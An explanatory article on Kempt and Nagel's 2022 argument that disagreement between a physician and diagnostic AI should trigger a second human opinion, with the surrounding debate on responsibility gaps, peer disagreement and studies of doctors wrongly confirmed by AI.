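# Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel on second opinions, responsibility and AI diagnosis

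## Second opinions, AI diagnosis and responsibility before the paper

A second opinion is one doctor's diagnosis of a patient whom another doctor has already diagnosed. During the 2010s, software that analyses scans and patient records became good enough in some specialties for ethicists and hospitals to ask whether it could give second opinions. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, of the Applied Ethics Group at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, examined that proposal in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* put online in December 2021. They proposed that doctors should consult another doctor when the software's diagnosis differs from their own, and rejected simply replacing the second doctor with software.

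Suppose a doctor reads a CT scan as normal, but an AI system flags a tumour on it. The doctor looks again and still sees nothing. The system marks a spot on the image, perhaps with a probability, but without reasons that the doctor could test. The doctor will have to explain ignoring the flag if the patient has cancer, and may have to explain following it if it leads to a needless biopsy. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) open *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* with nearly the same case and describe the questions it raises as unresolved.

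### What a second opinion is for

Some misdiagnoses are nobody's mistake. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a plain-language summary of their paper, Kempt and Nagel give the example of the first Covid-19 patients, whom doctors could not have diagnosed correctly because nobody yet knew the disease. Second opinions address errors in which the knowledge exists but a doctor misapplies it. A false negative delays treatment, while a false positive frightens the patient and can lead to painful tests or treatment for a disease the patient does not have.

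The request for a second opinion can come from the patient, the doctor or a standing rule of the institution. On Kempt and Nagel's account, a second opinion differs from casual advice because the second doctor works from all the evidence the first one had and takes as much care as if the case were new. The second doctor may agree, which gives the first more confidence. They may find too little evidence for any diagnosis, so the first doctor has to order more tests. Or they may reach a different diagnosis, which gives the two doctors a disagreement to discuss.

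The physician-in-charge makes the first diagnosis, decides on the final one and in most cases carries the legal liability. But others can share the moral responsibility. If a colleague talks the physician-in-charge out of a correct diagnosis, it would be unreasonable to blame only the physician-in-charge.

### Software that makes its own diagnosis

Plenty of medical software only supplies information, and nobody would call its output an opinion. To distinguish it from software that does give opinions, Kempt and Nagel use a five-level scale from the cardiologist Eric Topol. First-level software gives the doctor supplementary information. Second-level software makes its own recommendations, but only on parts of the problem that someone has already singled out. Third-level software produces a complete diagnosis under a doctor's supervision, and the doctor has the final say. Fourth-level software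 also gathers the evidence, and humans decide only on the treatment. Fifth-level software handles everything from diagnosis to treatment.

The proposal to use AI for second opinions concerns levels three and four, since levels one and two have no AI diagnosis to compare with the doctor's and level five has no doctor. Levels three and four use diagnostic AI, which produces its own diagnosis from a patient's data. Kempt and Nagel call such a system an AI-based decision support system, or AI-DSS.

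Calling a medical AI "support" can mislead, because the AI may do the task itself. IBM sold Watson for Oncology, the best-known medical AI of the late 2010s, as an aid to oncologists choosing cancer treatments. But Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela observe in *Ethics of medical AI* that Watson supported the decision by carrying out the task, ranking the treatments and sorting them into green, amber and red. A hospital could give that ranking very little weight or almost all of it without changing the software. The three authors also separate two reasons for handing a task to a machine: it does the task better, or it does it more cheaply and frees the doctor's time. Only the second reason can apply to a machine that merely matches doctors.

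IBM's evidence at the time mostly measured how often Watson agreed with doctors, not how often either was right. In a 2017 study from India, which IBM funded, Watson's recommendations matched those of local experts in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81.0% of colon cancer cases. The researchers counted a match whenever the experts' choice appeared in the green or amber groups.

Watson was also the system in the case that introduced automated second opinions to medical ethics. In *Should Watson Be Consulted for a Second Opinion?*, Luxton (2019) discusses a fictional oncologist, Dr O, whose leukaemia patient has grown worse despite several weeks of chemotherapy. Dr O has heard that doctors in Tokyo used Watson to identify a rare leukaemia in a similar patient, and wonders whether to try it. Manipal Hospitals in India was already offering patients Watson's advice through its website as an expert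 second opinion, with a physician as intermediary.

Luxton argues that Watson should assist and never decide, and that patients should know their doctor is using it. A doctor who follows its drug recommendation and overlooks a contraindication, assuming that the system had checked for it, could face a malpractice claim. But Luxton thinks that if such systems prove effective, failing to consult them may one day be unethical and expose doctors to liability too. When the system's output conflicts with the doctor's judgment, Luxton wants the doctor to be able to support the decision to follow it or not. He concedes that the grounds for the output may not be apparent to anyone, and suggests an audit trail as a partial remedy. He does not explain how a doctor could defend either decision when nobody can see those grounds.

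### The responsibility gap

Philosophers called part of this difficulty a responsibility gap, a situation in which a machine's output causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. Blaming such a machine makes no sense, and blaming its makers and operators seems unfair because they cannot fully predict or control what it will do once it has learned from new data.

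Kempt and Nagel list among the attractions of AI second opinions that they seem safe in this respect, because a doctor still makes the final call, but they go on to dispute this. A colleague who gives a bad second opinion bears professional and legal responsibility for it. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts this with an algorithm's second opinion, which leaves the clinician solely responsible for a conclusion that relies heavily on a contribution the clinician cannot inspect. In the scan case, the hospital bought the system, a company trained it and the doctor relied on it, so each had some part in the outcome and can blame the others.

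### Peers, disagreement and equal weight

The other half of the background comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. Epistemic peers are people who are about equally well informed and competent on a question. A peer disagreement occurs when they have the same evidence but disagree.

Two radiologists with similar training and track records might disagree about the same scan and patient history. One puts the probability that a lump is malignant at 20%, the other at 80%, and neither has any independent reason to think the other is tired or careless. On the equal weight view, each should count the other's opinion as much as their own, so the disagreement should make both less confident. In the simplest version, they average their estimates and both arrive at 50%. Defenders of the rival steadfast view hold that a person may reasonably keep their own reading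 of the evidence even after learning that a peer reads it differently.

Both views are about how confident the radiologists should be while they disagree, not about what the lump is. In a hospital, the radiologists would go on to compare reasons. One might point to the lump's ragged edge, the other might remember an old scar in the same place, and perhaps one of them would change their mind.

The arithmetic is easy to apply to a machine's opinion. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" in which a doctor and an algorithm answer the same clinical question and someone then balances the two answers. One way is to add the two probabilities for each candidate diagnosis and rescale the totals to sum to one. If the doctor gives pneumonia 0.7 and a blood clot in the lung 0.3, and the algorithm gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the results are 0.45 and 0.55, so the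 clot becomes the more likely diagnosis.

Whether a machine should get that treatment is a separate question. Pozzi and colleagues point out that philosophers judge peerhood partly by intelligence and freedom from bias, which are hard to compare even between two people and hardly apply to software.

### Reasons to defer, and what deferring costs

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens worked through such a clash in 2020. In their example, a doctor is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, and an algorithm reports another with similar confidence. Should she wake her superior, or would the superior be right to be annoyed, since the algorithm has given a clear answer?

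They doubt that she can settle it by weighing the two confidence scores. Neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most image-reading AI, tended to be overconfident, and people don't report their own confidence on a strict mathematical scale, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing from both. Nor can she get an explanation from the algorithm. Grote and Berens take the equal weight view to favour deferring to the algorithm and the steadfast view to favour holding firm, and they call the result a stalemate. But equal weight alone would leave her undecided between the two diseases. To defer, she needs a further reason to trust the algorithm more than herself. They do supply one, which is that developers probably trained and tested the algorithm on the judgments of several experts, so deferring can seem reasonable, especially for a novice.

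Pozzi and colleagues class this as a "deference approach". That label fits the passage better than the whole argument, because Grote and Berens go on to say that a doctor's decision to defer lacks proper support as long as she cannot assess how reliable the algorithm is in the case before her. They also point out that a doctor who defers has an excuse if things go wrong, while one who overrules the algorithm and errs looks reckless. This encourages defensive medicine, in which doctors choose what protects them from blame. The patient, meanwhile, has to consent to treatment without learning what the diagnosis is based on.

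Bjerring and Busch make a stronger claim about deference in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They assume a system that surpasses doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, rather than a peer. They argue that, just as a general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI image should adopt a specialist's reading, the specialist should adopt the system's. They allow that a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis, for instance, might override this duty.

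They assumed a superior system, but cited results that made the assumption look plausible at the time. In a 2018 study, an AI system made errors in 5.5% of referral decisions for retinal disease, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap narrowed considerably when the clinicians could also see patient histories and notes. In a 2016 study, a classifier got 12 of 15 brain scans right, while two neuroradiologists got 7 and 8. These results don't show how well current systems perform.

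A machine that is more accurate than a doctor on average can still be wrong when they disagree. If the machine is right in 95% of cases and the doctor in 90%, with only two possible answers and independent errors, they will disagree about 140 times over 1,000 patients. The machine will be right in about 95 of those disagreements and the doctor in about 45. A doctor who always defers to the machine will be right more often than one who never does, but will still get about a third of the disputed cases wrong, and can't tell from the accuracy figures which ones.

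Bjerring and Busch themselves worry about the patient. They imagine Mary, who has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer according to a highly accurate network that uses hundreds of variables. When she asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can only cite the network's record. If the network then ranks removing both breasts above the hormonal treatment Mary would prefer, the doctor cannot explain that either. In patient-centred medicine, doctor and patient are supposed to decide together using shared information, but here neither has that information. The doctor therefore cannot fulfil her duty to follow the evidence without failing in her duty to Mary. Bjerring and Busch describe this conflict but do not claim to resolve it.

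### Two ways to make the problem smaller

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, disagrees that opacity is such a loss. London describes a traditional picture in which experts can justify a recommendation by tracing it to the causal relationships and principles of their field, but thinks medicine often falls short of this. Doctors rely on treatments whose mechanism nobody understands well, and much of their causal knowledge is fragmentary. If they may do that, London argues, the opacity of machine learning is not radically new, and the demand for explanations should not take priority over accuracy.

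Bjerring and Busch reply that ordinary medical ignorance is rarely total. Even when nobody knows why a drug works, a doctor can tell the patient who took part in the trials and how large the effect was. A neural network, they say, might base its output on a combination of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that makes sense to no one. This is convincing for the extreme case, and they admit that many usable systems will be less opaque. It is weaker as a general contrast with drugs, because developers can also report which patients they tested a system on and how well it did. The debate continued after Kempt and Nagel's paper appeared. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, for example, defended interpretable systems in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022).

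In a 2021 paper on decision support in the clinic, Matthias Braun and colleagues offered a way to avoid the language of disagreement. As Kempt and Nagel report the argument, most diagnoses are so uncertain that two differing ones seldom contradict each other outright; they reflect different weightings of the same possibilities. An AI output that differs from the doctor's view is therefore one more piece of evidence, like an unexpected blood value, and the doctor must still balance the probabilities and answer for the decision. On this view, the AI does not add to the burden of justification, the duty to give reasons for keeping or changing a diagnosis.

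The proposal suits a system that returns a list of probabilities better than one that flags a tumour on a scan the doctor has called normal. Its drawback is that the same description fits a human colleague's second opinion, which would then also be mere evidence that the doctor could weigh without talking to the colleague. Braun and colleagues themselves recognised that the proposal does not make responsibility simple. They argued that the more complex the system, the less plausible it is to expect a doctor to question its output, so either responsible doctors will have to forgo some powerful tools or medicine will have to rethink whom it holds responsible and liable.

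## Kempt and Nagel's argument and the rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel first work out what doctors owe each other when they give second opinions, and then ask whether software that replaced the second doctor could provide the same.

### Three ways to get a second opinion

A patient may ask for a second opinion because they doubt the diagnosis or want to know whether the proposed treatment is necessary. A physician may ask for one because they feel unsure, or because a colleague knows more about the disease. Other second opinions depend on the kind of case. In German breast screening, a second doctor reads every mammogram because doctors often read the images very differently, and both missed cancers and false alarms do serious harm. Kempt and Nagel also include in this group the conferences where specialists from several fields work out a diagnosis together, as they do for certain cancers.

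When a physician asks for a second opinion, the request is often informal and hard to tell from ordinary talk between radiologists. Kempt and Nagel still hold it to the same standard of care, so the physician must not withhold evidence to get the answer they want.

Kempt and Nagel infer shared responsibility from this duty of care. Surgeons and anaesthetists share responsibility for an operation because it fails if either of them fails. Doctors who diagnose a patient together contribute thinking instead of physical work, but a mistake by any of them can still harm the patient. The claim is about moral responsibility. Kempt and Nagel don't propose changing the legal rules, and suggest that these may concentrate liability on one doctor so as not to discourage colleagues from helping. The comparison with surgery fits a cancer conference better than a second opinion the patient has sought elsewhere,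 because the two doctors may then never speak.

### How doctors resolve a disagreement

If a colleague reaches the same diagnosis, the physician-in-charge has no reason to suspect a mistake and is justified in going ahead, even if both later turn out to be wrong. If the colleague reaches a different diagnosis, the physician-in-charge bears the burden of justification and cannot dismiss that diagnosis without giving a reason. Kempt and Nagel treat this as peer disagreement and adopt the equal weight view, so the physician-in-charge should also become less confident.

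The disagreement is resolved by exchanging reasons. On this account, experts are good at assessing evidence, drawing conclusions from it and recognising what they don't know, but they have no private access to the facts. They can explain all of this to a colleague, who can challenge it. Ideally, the final diagnosis then includes an explanation of why one opinion prevailed over the other.

The equal weight view does not require peers to exchange reasons. Two doctors can average their estimates without talking, and a reliable machine's estimate might merit equal weight on the same basis. The case against treating AI as a peer therefore depends on a further condition, that peers can give each other reasons. Kempt and Nagel also write that only licensed physicians count as equals in diagnosis. That would exclude every machine, however good its explanations, and would make their discussion of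 explanation unnecessary. The condition about reasons is the better argument, since a legislature could decide to license software.

### What the machine lacks

Doctors can't fully describe how they arrive at a diagnosis, and Kempt and Nagel grant that this makes them resemble a neural network. But a doctor explains a diagnosis by citing the evidence and medical theory that support it, not their own mental processes. A description of a network's training data and internal connections doesn't give that kind of explanation. A good track record doesn't either, because it is the same for every patient and so can't show why the machine should be right about a particular one.

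Some tools, such as LIME, offer partial explanations. LIME estimates which features of the input mattered most for a particular output, and Kempt and Nagel admit that such features come fairly close to reasons. It might show, for example, that a cancer warning depended mainly on one patch of a scan. The doctor looks at the patch, sees a ragged edge and concludes that the edge explains the warning. But the doctor supplied that explanation, and the system may have picked up something else in the patch. Doctors can thus read reasons into an interpretable model's output. Kempt and Nagel consider such a model useful as extra evidence, but not as an independent check on the doctor's opinion.

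The machine does not respond to reasons either. If a doctor points out that a suspicious shadow is an old scar, a colleague may withdraw the diagnosis, but the machine's output depends only on the data. The doctor could adjust the machine's settings until the result looks sensible, but would then be using it to confirm what they already believed. Kempt and Nagel were writing about the pattern-recognition systems of 2021, before language models that can reply to objections in words were widely used.

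All this leaves the physician-in-charge in a difficult position when the AI contradicts them. They can't ignore the output, because the hospital uses the system to check their work. But they can't confirm the AI's diagnosis if they adopt it, or explain what is wrong with it if they reject it. When two doctors disagree, both have to defend their views, but here only the physician-in-charge has to. Kempt and Nagel therefore reject the proposal to simply replace the second doctor with a machine.

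### The argument from accuracy

An opponent can reply that accuracy makes up for the missing reasons. Regulators certify diagnostic AI only if it meets a standard, much as doctors must qualify for a licence. A doctor who errs by following an accurate system had good grounds for following it and deserves less blame. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose side effects they often cannot trace to a specific cause. Society tolerates that risk and has rules for compensating those who are harmed, and it could treat the errors of diagnostic AI the same way.

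Kempt and Nagel answer that following the more accurate party determines which diagnosis to use but doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a physician who switches to the other diagnosis still doesn't know why it should be correct. They add that a machine behaves but does not act, and that only actions can be explained with reasons. If the machine's record of accuracy excused the physician from making a diagnosis, nobody would be responsible for a mistake.

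This is a good answer to a doctor who wants to be excused. It is weaker against the comparison with drugs, because a compensation scheme can compensate patients even when nobody is to blame. Kempt and Nagel would have to show why patients should care about having someone to hold responsible even if the alternative is fewer errors and reliable compensation, but they mostly take this for granted.

Kempt and Nagel cite *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) for the accuracy argument, but that paper mainly reviews methods by which a model can estimate its own uncertainty and give no answer when the uncertainty is too high. A system built that way might contradict doctors less often, since it would give no answer in some of the doubtful cases.

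### The colleague who dies

To support their position, Kempt and Nagel imagine a physician who consults a colleague with an excellent record. The colleague gives a different diagnosis but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think we would not allow the physician to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. A physician whom an AI contradicts is in much the same situation and should ask somebody else.

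Asking somebody else does seem right, but probably not for the reason Kempt and Nagel give. Suppose the dead colleague had left two pages of notes explaining the diagnosis. The physician could check the notes against the evidence and, if they held up, adopt the diagnosis, even though the colleague could not be held responsible. Now suppose the colleague is alive but refuses to explain. The physician would have someone to hold responsible but still little basis for a change of mind. Having the colleague's reasons is what matters in both cases, so the analogy supports Kempt and Nagel's point about reasons much better than their point about responsibility.

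### The rule and its application

Under the rule of disagreement, the physician-in-charge makes a diagnosis before the diagnostic AI produces its own. If the two agree, the physician may proceed. If the AI's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, Kempt and Nagel write, "it shall count as disagreement requiring a second opinion of another physician". They need the words "count as" because they have just argued that nobody can have a peer disagreement with a machine. The rule treats the conflict as a disagreement so that the physician will consult a person with whom they can have a real one.

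When a patient asks for a second opinion, the AI reviews the evidence, possibly through a service independent of the doctor. If the AI agrees with the doctor, this can restore some of the patient's trust and saves another doctor's time. If it disagrees, the patient sees a second physician and no time is saved. Kempt and Nagel say these requests are often a sign of distrust in a low-stakes setting. That is doubtful for a patient who wants to know whether an operation is necessary, and someone who distrusts their doctor may not find a machine's agreement very reassuring.

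A physician who asked the AI for a second opinion may take its agreement as grounds for more confidence, and turns to another physician if it disagrees. Kempt and Nagel remark that peer disagreement is not an issue here because these requests are mostly informal. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier insistence that an informal request deserves the same care as any other. They also overlook physicians who ask a colleague because of the colleague's special expertise, and who want to learn something as well as have the diagnosis checked.

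For second opinions that depend on the kind of case, Kempt and Nagel return to breast screening, where they say that problems arise only if the two opinions conflict. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a different procedure in Germany, where two radiologists read the images independently and a consensus conference follows if at least one of them finds the case suspicious. Even if both radiologists agree that a mammogram looks suspicious, they must still discuss it with a head radiologist.

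Of the 461,818 women in the study, 54,337 had their images discussed at a conference, but doctors recalled only 19,330 for further tests. The figures don't separate the cases in which both radiologists were suspicious from those in which only one was. If an AI replaced one of the radiologists and the rule applied as written, a woman whose mammogram looked suspicious to both the doctor and the AI would go straight to further tests, because the two agreed. Keeping the conference in such cases would require an exception to the rule. At least two doctors currently read each mammogram independently, according to *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (2025), a review by Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS).

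Kempt and Nagel would also let an AI check the recommendation of a cancer conference, though they doubt that this will happen soon. If the AI disagreed with the specialists, they would have to consult another physician.

### Limits that Kempt and Nagel accept

The rule works only if the physician makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In their blog post of December 2021, Kempt and Nagel worry that physicians will look at the AI's diagnosis and then construct their own to match. As remedies, they suggest professional ethics and software that only reacts to a diagnosis the physician has already made. In the paper, they compare the danger to that of drivers letting a partly automated car drive itself, sometimes with fatal results. They are less worried that physicians will lose their skills, since physicians would still make every first diagnosis and settle every conflict.

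The screening software that Eisemann and colleagues studied has a feature that raises an alert only after the radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious, and only if the software rates them highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose alerts were accepted had breast cancer. So reactive software is feasible and useful, although the alert prompts the same radiologist to look again, whereas Kempt and Nagel would bring in another. A second feature tags more than half of all examinations as normal before anyone reads them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on examinations without a tag. Part of the difference is probably because the tagged images were easier to read, but it is also what one would expect if doctors look less closely once they know the software's result.

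Kempt and Nagel also concede that, under the rule, AI loses much of the efficiency that makes it attractive. A doctor still has to diagnose every patient first, even though the system may need only seconds. Whether the rule saves any work depends on what it replaces. Suppose the doctor and the AI disagree about 140 of 1,000 patients. In a screening programme where a second doctor reads every case, the second doctor would no longer have to read the other 860. In a clinic where doctors seldom ask for second opinions, the rule could add up to 140 consultations.

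Finally, the rule assumes that there are doctors to consult. Where there are none, but laypeople can use the AI, Kempt and Nagel think the duty to provide care outweighs the concern about responsibility. They don't discuss a rural clinic with only one doctor, who could make the first diagnosis but might have nobody to call when the AI contradicts it.

### Where the wording leaves gaps

In the introduction to their paper, Kempt and Nagel allow AI second opinions unless they deviate "too far" from the physician's. But the rule itself has no threshold and applies when the AI "contradicts" the physician. This matters whenever a diagnosis is more than a yes or a no. A physician and an AI may rank the same two diseases in a different order, which on Braun and colleagues' view is hardly a contradiction. A strict reading of "contradicts" would send many such cases to a second physician, while a loose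 one would miss some serious conflicts. Kempt and Nagel don't say who should set the threshold or how.

Agreement has a similar problem. In explaining the rule, Kempt and Nagel write that no discussion is necessary if the second opinion matches the first with sufficiently high confidence. The rule itself omits that condition, so it is unclear what should happen when the AI weakly supports the physician's diagnosis. It is also unclear what should happen when the AI finds too little evidence for any diagnosis, although they count this among the useful results of a human second opinion.

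Kempt and Nagel say even less about what happens after the second physician arrives. They write that two physicians will then have confirmed the diagnosis, which assumes that the second agrees with the first. If the second physician agrees with the AI instead, the physicians could discuss their reasons as they would in any other disagreement, with the physician-in-charge making the final decision. Or the majority could win, as Kempt and Nagel suggest in the blog post, where they call for a human third opinion to break the tie. Discussion fits their argument better, because counting votes would give the AI a say equal to a doctor's and would produce a decision without resolving the disagreement.

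On paper, the vote is more accurate than deferring to the AI. If, as before, the AI is right in 95% of cases and doctors are right in 90%, all with independent errors, deferring to the AI gives the right answer in about 95 of the 140 disputed cases, while following the second physician gives it in about 126. The real advantage would be smaller and might disappear, because disputed cases are likely to be harder than average and doctors with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Still, an opponent who cares only about accuracy has some reason to accept the rule.

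A majority is impossible if the second physician proposes a third diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues raise this possibility for treatment decisions and point out that the two physicians can exchange reasons, but that this will not overcome the disagreement with the AI. That disagreement also remains if both physicians reject the AI's diagnosis. They can defend their own, but they still can't explain how the AI arrived at a different one. Kempt and Nagel also don't specify whether the second physician should know the AI's diagnosis beforehand. Knowing it might sway them, but withholding it could leave the AI's finding unexamined. In a companion paper, *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (2022), Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel let the physician-in-charge break a tie with the AI alone.

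### Whether the rule closes the responsibility gap

Kempt and Nagel deny that AI can give a second opinion in the full sense, yet under their rule a human second opinion is unnecessary when the AI agrees with the physician-in-charge. They defend this by treating the AI's agreement as confirming evidence from a reliable tool, which nobody needs to argue with. Their position is consistent if agreement requires no exchange of reasons, but Jongsma and Sand (2022) dispute that premise in *Agree to disagree*. The rule also has a drawback on Kempt and Nagel's own account of responsibility, because a physician whose diagnosis is confirmed by the AI instead of a colleague has had it checked but no longer shares responsibility for it with anyone.

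This does not by itself create a responsibility gap. A physician who examined the patient and reached a diagnosis for their own reasons can fairly answer for it, whatever the AI added afterwards. If the AI contradicts the diagnosis, the two physicians can answer for what they decide together. The rule avoids the gap by never letting the machine's output settle a diagnosis on its own. It does not close the gap by establishing who answers for the machine's contribution, and Kempt and Nagel themselves mostly write of avoiding the question. Their solution works only if the physician reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result. If the physician sees the result first and bases the diagnosis on it, the file will show two opinions in agreement, nobody will call a second physician, and the physician will answer for a diagnosis that really came from the machine.

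## The 2022 commentaries and the problem of mistaken agreement

Under the rule of disagreement, a physician whose diagnosis the AI confirms can go ahead without consulting anyone. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published three short commentaries alongside Kempt and Nagel's paper in 2022. According to one of them, agreement with an AI needs as much justification as disagreement. Kempt and Nagel do not appear to have published a reply.

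### Does agreement need reasons?

Jongsma and Sand begin by arguing that a physician who requests a second opinion should be able to say why they were unsure, why they chose this colleague and what they learned, whatever the colleague concluded. This demand is fair, but it is not a strong objection to the rule. A physician can meet it without knowing why the colleague reached the same diagnosis, and in a screening programme where every image gets a second reading, there is no request to explain.

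Jongsma and Sand argue more convincingly that two doctors who name the same disease may have relied on different evidence, or one may have been lucky. Until they compare reasons, neither knows whether the other's opinion supports their own. For example, a dermatologist might think a mole is malignant because of its uneven colour, while an AI classifies it as malignant only because the photograph shows a surgeon's ink mark next to it. The AI's diagnosis then gives the dermatologist no support. Jongsma and Sand add that doctors test each other's competence by exchanging reasons, so a colleague's title alone should not reassure anyone in a difficult case. A physician cannot exchange reasons with an opaque system, and so can explain neither its agreement nor its disagreement.

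They allow that opacity matters less in some tasks than in others, depending on how uncertain the link is between the disease and the features a model uses to detect it. They give the visual diagnosis of skin cancer as a task where this uncertainty is low. Doctors do know a good deal about how malignant moles look, but as the ink mark example shows, this helps only if the model's output depends on the mole.

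Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule would have to require another physician's opinion after every AI opinion, whether or not the AI agreed with the doctor. AI would then make diagnosis slower instead of saving time. They regard this as a possible reason to reject the rule.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A physician faces an objection they can't answer when the AI contradicts them, but when it agrees they face no objection and can still defend the diagnosis with their own reasons, though they may not be entitled to any extra confidence in it. A lot therefore depends on whether the case needed a second opinion. If it didn't, the physician can proceed as if nobody had used the AI. But where a second opinion is needed, as in breast screening, Jongsma and Sand have a serious objection, because an output that adds no support can hardly replace a second reader. Kempt and Nagel treat the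 AI's agreement as evidence from a reliable tool, but how good that evidence is depends on how often the physician and the AI make the same mistakes.

Jongsma and Sand prefer remedies outside the single consultation. They mention research on interpretable AI, and they propose forward-looking responsibility, meaning duties to prevent harm instead of rules for assigning blame afterwards. Doctors would learn to check whether a system is becoming less accurate, whether it still protects patients' data and whether the data they feed it are good enough. These duties make sense under any rule. But to monitor accuracy properly, a hospital would have to re-examine some cases in which doctor and AI agreed, because otherwise nobody would discover that both were wrong.

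### Lang and Luxton

Benjamin Lang questions the human side of Kempt and Nagel's comparison. The title of his commentary, as listed on the University of Oxford's *Benjamin Lang* page, asks whether physicians who request a second opinion are "really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic". If they often aren't, a colleague and a machine differ less than Kempt and Nagel suppose. A physician who accepts a specialist's reading without discussion has no more reasons for it than one who accepts an AI's. Kempt and Nagel could answer that they describe how doctors ought to settle a disagreement, and that a physician can at least ask a colleague for reasons when it matters. That would be a weaker claim than saying that second opinions are exchanges of reasons.

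Lang also notes that the rule's benefits depend on physicians and AI disagreeing less often than physicians currently ask for second opinions.

In *AI decision-support*, Luxton (2022) finds the rule consistent with keeping a physician "in the loop" to continue checking AI systems as they become more autonomous. But Luxton observes that Kempt and Nagel see AI as a replacement for human cognitive labour, and asks in the subtitle whether the future holds "machine paternalism". Paternalism in medicine usually means deciding for patients, for their own good, without properly involving them. The remark about replacement fits what the rule permits when the AI agrees, even though Kempt and Nagel deny that AI can stand in for a colleague.

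### Three errors

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) took up the dispute in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, which the same journal published online in July 2024 and in print in June 2025. "XAI" stands for explainable AI, systems that come with some account of why they produced an output. In their view, the central question in the dispute is how often doctor and AI agree on the same wrong diagnosis, which they call false confirmation. Jongsma and Sand had a slightly different worry, that a physician who can't explain the AI's agreement has a problem even when the AI is right. But false confirmation is what harms patients, and researchers can try to measure it.

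The article distinguishes three errors, which the rule treats differently:

| Error | Doctor's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conflict | Wrong | Right | A second physician |
| False conflict | Right | Wrong | A second physician |
| False confirmation | Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Nothing |

A disagreement leads to an error only if the physician overrides a correct AI or gives in to a mistaken one. In both cases the disagreement at least warns the physician that something may be wrong, whereas false confirmation gives no warning. The scheme fits yes-or-no questions best. With more than two possible diagnoses, the physician and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree, and then the rule does call for a second physician.

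Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), includes the article and describes the experiment behind it. Eleven physicians assessed ten children for recurrent middle-ear infections, using facts such as the number of siblings, attendance at day care and whether the parents smoked. They judged each case first without help, then with an AI's answer, then with an explanation of how much each fact had contributed to that answer, giving 330 diagnoses in total. Rosenbacke had set the AI to be wrong in 40% of cases.

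False confirmation affected 22% of the diagnoses and accounted for more than two-thirds of all errors. The physicians hardly ever reconsidered a diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. One said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning." The explanations led them to question such a diagnosis in only one of 48 cases.

These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary practice. The experiment was tiny, and an AI that is wrong 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question is not much better than guessing. The two figures also imply that the physicians had already made the same mistake in more than half of the cases the AI got wrong. The physicians' behaviour is more informative. It wasn't foolish, because a mistaken confirmation looks exactly like a correct one and they had no particular reason to doubt either. They had also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, as Kempt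 and Nagel require. That safeguard stops a doctor from copying the AI, but it can't help when both have made the same mistake independently.

When doctor and AI disagreed, explanations tended to reduce true conflict errors, because physicians became more willing to accept the AI's view when it was correct, and to increase false conflict errors, because they also became more willing to accept it when it was mistaken. Explanations seem to have made the AI more persuasive in general, without helping physicians much to tell when it was right. The experiment gives little support to Jongsma and Sand's hope that more understandable systems will ease the problem of agreement.

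Rosenbacke's thesis also reanalyses a study of dermatologists diagnosing melanoma. The 15 best clinicians averaged 87.3% accuracy alone, 77.1% with the AI, and 81.5% when it also gave explanations. The weakest quarter improved from 50.3% to 66.6% with the AI and scored 65.9% with explanations. Rosenbacke suggests that the best clinicians abandoned correct diagnoses because of the AI's advice. That may be right, but chance could explain part of both changes, since people selected for an unusually good or bad score usually score closer to the average next time.

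### Does confirmation change what doctors do?

The ear-infection experiment doesn't show whether the AI's agreement influenced anyone, because physicians who kept a wrong diagnosis might have kept it without the AI. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, came closer to measuring such an influence. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. The experts first made their estimates alone and then, at least two weeks later, made them again after being shown an AI's estimate. In each round, they worked against a timer on half of the images.

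Because the answers were percentages, the researchers could measure how close the AI came to an expert's earlier mistake. If the correct figure was 40% and an expert had said 60%, for example, an AI estimate of 58% would nearly repeat the mistake. The closer the AI's estimate was to the expert's mistaken one, the more the expert's final answer tended to follow the AI. Experts also became more confident when the AI's estimate fitted their earlier judgment. Time pressure made them rely more on the AI overall but seemed to weaken the link with their earlier mistakes, which the researchers hadn't expected.

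Some of this link may arise because experts repeated earlier estimates that were already close to the AI's. Repetition doesn't explain the rise in confidence as easily. That rise matters for the rule because a physician who feels surer of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague. None of the experts had a colleague to consult, so we can't tell from the experiment how often a second pathologist would have caught the mistakes.

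### How often both are wrong

To estimate how common false confirmation is, Rosenbacke and colleagues multiply the doctor's error rate by the AI's. Both will be wrong in 25% of cases if each is right half the time, and in 0.01% if each is right 99% of the time. They conclude that false confirmation probably affects between 5% and 30% of joint decisions in most clinical settings.

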